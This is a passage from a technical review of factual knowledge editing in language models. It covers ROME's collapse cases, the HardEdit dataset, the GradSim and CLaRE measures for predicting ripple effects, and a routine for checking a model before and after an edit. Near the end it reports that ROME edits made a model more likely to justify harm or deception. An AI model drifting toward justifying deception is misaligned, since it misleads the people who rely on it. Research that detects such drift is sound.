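The numerator is the same near-zero number that caused the collapse. If the denominator is about 10, as in GPT-2 XL's normal cases, the fraction is about 0.004, so the mismatch almost cancels the edit instead of magnifying it as it did before.

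Yang and colleagues' remedy is to put one of the random openings before the question when using the edited model. This raised edit success on the cases that had previously caused collapse to 100% for both GPT models and 91% for LLaMA-2. Paraphrase generalisation was still only 17–33%, compared with 42–50% for normal cases, and having to add irrelevant text to certain questions is awkward.

r-ROME's effect on edit success is hard to see in averages over many edits. When Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 single CounterFact edits to GPT-J, r-ROME lowered edit success only from 99.92% to 99.74%, a difference of about nine edits. At the rate found earlier, about 19 of the 5,000 would have been collapse cases, so failures on those edits alone could explain the drop. On GPT-2 XL, edit success fell by about one percentage point.

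They also report a gain in GPT-J's neighbourhood score, from 75.8% to 80.6%. The true gain may be smaller, because Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues measured 79% for ROME on GPT-J. The paper lists the same 75.8% for the original ROME on GPT-2 XL, which may be a copying error.

The difference was much larger when Gupta and colleagues applied the 5,000 edits to GPT-J in sequence. Their third version, p-ROME, uses the bare key everywhere. All scores are percentages.

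| Editor | Edit success | Paraphrases | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| r-ROME | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |
| p-ROME | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 |

With the original code, the model's scores on other tasks dropped suddenly when the sequence of edits reached a harmful one. With r-ROME, the weight change grew smoothly and nothing collapsed suddenly. But r-ROME's neighbourhood score was still 21 points lower after the sequence than after single edits, so the fix removes one cause of damage but not the gradual interference between facts.

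*KnowledgeDebugger* repeated the collapse test in 2026 with three new ROME edits to GPT-2 XL. "Sri Lanka" came first in its prompt but was more than one token long. "Germany" was a single token but came in the middle, in "The capital of Germany is". Only "China", in the edit that moved the country to Antarctica, was both a single token and the first word, and only that edit caused a collapse. That edit's denominator and the size of its weight change were about three orders of magnitude outside the normal range. With r-ROME, both values and perplexity returned to normal. The pattern held for all three edits, though that is a small sample.

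### HardEdit

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues used the subject pattern to build HardEdit, a dataset of harmful edits, before anyone had published the cause. They had GPT-3.5 list about 400 well-known one-word subjects, including scientists, artists, cities and countries. They then gave it ten subjects at a time, with examples of harmful CounterFact edits, and asked for new false facts with the subject at the start of the prompt. They kept the 469 edits that made GPT-2 XL collapse.

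About a third of the edits that fitted the pattern were harmful, nearly 100 times the rate for CounterFact as a whole. The pattern is a strong warning sign, but most of the edits that fitted it were harmless. One reason for these false alarms may be that a single word is not always a single token. The denominator is closer to the cause and should be a better predictor, but Yang and colleagues published only its averages and did not report how well a cut-off would separate harmful edits from harmless ones.

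HardEdit is less useful for testing editors in general. Its edits were included because they triggered a fault in one editor's code on one model, so an editor without that fault could pass and still damage a model in other ways. An editor can also pass because its edits fail. MEMIT kept GPT-2 XL's perplexity below 546 through all 469 edits in sequence, but only about 1.3% of those edits succeeded.

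### Comparing gradients to predict which facts will change

Most edits do not ruin the model, but they may still change other facts. To predict which facts will change, researchers measure how closely each one is tied to the edited fact inside the model.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed GradSim, which compares the gradients of two facts:

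GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

Here q is a question about a fact, a is its original answer and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The gradient gives the direction to move the weights to make the answer more likely. If two gradients point the same way, a small weight change that makes one answer less likely should also make the other less likely.

Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B with ROME and MEMIT and tested them on RippleEdits, the benchmark from Cohen and colleagues. For facts that should change after an edit, GradSim had a correlation of up to 0.85 with how well the model adopted the new answer. Part of that correlation may arise because the points formed two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A correlation across two clusters can be high even if GradSim predicts little within either.

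The correlation was not significant for facts that should stay the same, so GradSim could help predict whether an edit would spread where it should, but not its side effects.

Gradient similarity (GradSim) did help to explain some errors. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, models answered "Syria" when asked which language he speaks. The gradient for the edited fact was much more similar to the gradient for answering "Syria" to that question than to the gradient for answering "Arabic". Models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients for the plain and negated statements were very similar. High GradSim can thus lead an edit to cause wrong answers to other prompts, although the paper's conclusion links such failures to low GradSim.

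### Comparing internal representations

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, introduced a cheaper measure called CLaRE (Critical Layer Representation Entanglement):

CLaRE(i, j) = cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

The vector hᵢ is the model's internal state at the last token of the subject's name in fact i. Baser and colleagues take it from the deepest layer that causal tracing links to factual recall. If nobody has traced the model, a layer about a third of the way through it works almost as well.

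They collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects from three existing datasets. For each of three models, they chose 1,000 pairs of facts, one to edit and one to watch. They measured the edit's effect on the second fact by the absolute change in the log-probability of its original answer and, separately, by the distance between the model's raw scores for all possible next tokens before and after the edit. The table shows the range of rank correlations across ROME, MEMIT, PRUNE, RECT and AlphaEdit.

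| Model | Change measured | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Log-probability | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL | Raw scores | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J | Log-probability | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| GPT-J | Raw scores | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | Log-probability | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | Raw scores | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

GradSim did better here than on Qin and colleagues' facts that should stay the same, possibly because Qin and colleagues kept the sign of each change and Baser and colleagues dropped it. If facts more similar to the edited one change more, but in either direction, signed scores would show no correlation with GradSim and unsigned scores would show a clear one.

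CLaRE also needs less time and memory than GradSim. For LLaMA-3, comparing two facts took 0.31 seconds and 32 GB of memory with CLaRE, about a third of the 0.92 seconds and 92 GB that GradSim needed. The difference in storage is much larger, because GradSim keeps one number for every weight in the model. A single LLaMA-3 fact takes up about 32 GB with GradSim and 16 KB with CLaRE, and the whole collection takes up about 370 TB and 190 MB respectively.

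CLaRE's correlations probably overstate how well it would work in practice, for several reasons:

- Baser and colleagues picked the pairs to cover a wide range of changes under AlphaEdit. In a random sample, most changes would be small and harder to rank.
- If two prompts begin with the same subject, the model's state at the end of the name is identical and CLaRE is 1. Facts about the edited subject are already known to be vulnerable, so such pairs could account for some of the correlation.
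- The paper's analysis by layer gives lower correlations for LLaMA-3 at the same layer, between 0.62 and 0.71 for the raw scores, although it describes the pairs and editors as the same.
- Neither measure of change records whether the answer became wrong. Adding the same amount to every raw score would even count as a large change while leaving all the probabilities as they were.

Baser and colleagues suggest a cosine of 0.7 as the boundary between low and high risk, and they acknowledge false alarms. When an edit made London the capital of Denmark, the fact about Sweden's capital had a CLaRE score of 0.88, but the log-probability of "Stockholm" changed by only 0.07. Some of the other cases they count as false alarms look more like correct warnings. An edit to the official language of the Italian Republic changed the log-probability of "Dutch" for the Dutch Republic by 2.12. They call this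 change minimal, but if the logarithms are natural, the probability rose or fell about eightfold.

The boundary also flags very different numbers of facts in different models. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship scored above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts, or 11% of the collection. The highest count for any fact was 296 in GPT-2 XL and 89 in LLaMA-3. The paper says an edit "affects" these facts, but the counts only measure how many facts have similar representations. CLaRE can help predict which facts will change, but it cannot yet identify which edits to avoid, because the experiments do not establish that editing a fact with many such neighbours does more damage overall.

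Baser and colleagues compared CLaRE only with GradSim. Hu and colleagues' measure of key overlap, p, would also have been a natural comparison, because it comes directly from ROME's equation and, like CLaRE, needs no gradients for each fact.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that, in ordinary fine-tuning, overlap between subjects' keys predicts which stored facts a model forgets. According to the paper, a model is also less likely to forget a fact if it originally preferred the right answer by a wide margin. CLaRE doesn't use this margin, so adding it might predict wrong answers better. Adding the answer's popularity, which predicted flips in the FACTPROP tests, could also help.

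### Judging the edited model

Once an edit exists, the editor can measure the damage instead of predicting it from the fact alone. The editor can check the size of the weight change before anyone uses the new weights. Gupta and colleagues found that ROME's harmful edits formed a separate cluster with unusually large changes. Anand showed with a noise control that size is less informative for other kinds of damage.

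Perplexity can confirm that a model has collapsed, but it does not show which answers have changed. It is also difficult to predict these changes from the edited model, and Anand's per-question measure was of little use after MEMIT edits.

### A check before and after an edit

These results suggest a practical routine. Before the edit:

1. Use a version of ROME with consistent keys. If the subject is the first word of the prompt, test the edit both with and without text in front of it.
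2. Make about 100 trial edits on copies of the model to learn the normal size of the weight change. Investigate any edit far outside that range.
3. Use CLaRE to list the facts closest to the edited one. Add other facts about the same subject, some with popular answers, and a random sample for comparison. Record the model's answers and their probabilities.

After the edit:

1. Measure perplexity on the same 50 or more sentences as before. Compare it with the original value, not just with the collapse threshold.
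2. Ask the edited question in several wordings, so that an edit that did nothing does not count as safe.
3. Ask the recorded questions again and let the model write full answers.
4. Run a benchmark that requires worked answers if any of these results look unusual, and at regular intervals during a long sequence of edits.

The trial edits would have exposed the China edit immediately. The list of similar facts should catch many changes that a random sample would miss. But the routine would not reliably detect changes in how the model weighs conflicting documents, treats demographic groups or responds to dangerous requests, because none of its questions test these.

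It could also miss a change in the topics the model writes about. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compared a model before and after a set of ROME edits. The probabilities of its answers to yes-or-no questions about its attitudes hardly changed. In free text, the edited model often ignored the prompt and wrote about the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, apparently because some of the edits concerned places such as Tirana. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. To find this kind of drift, someone has to read long answers to prompts unrelated to the edits, or have another model compare them.
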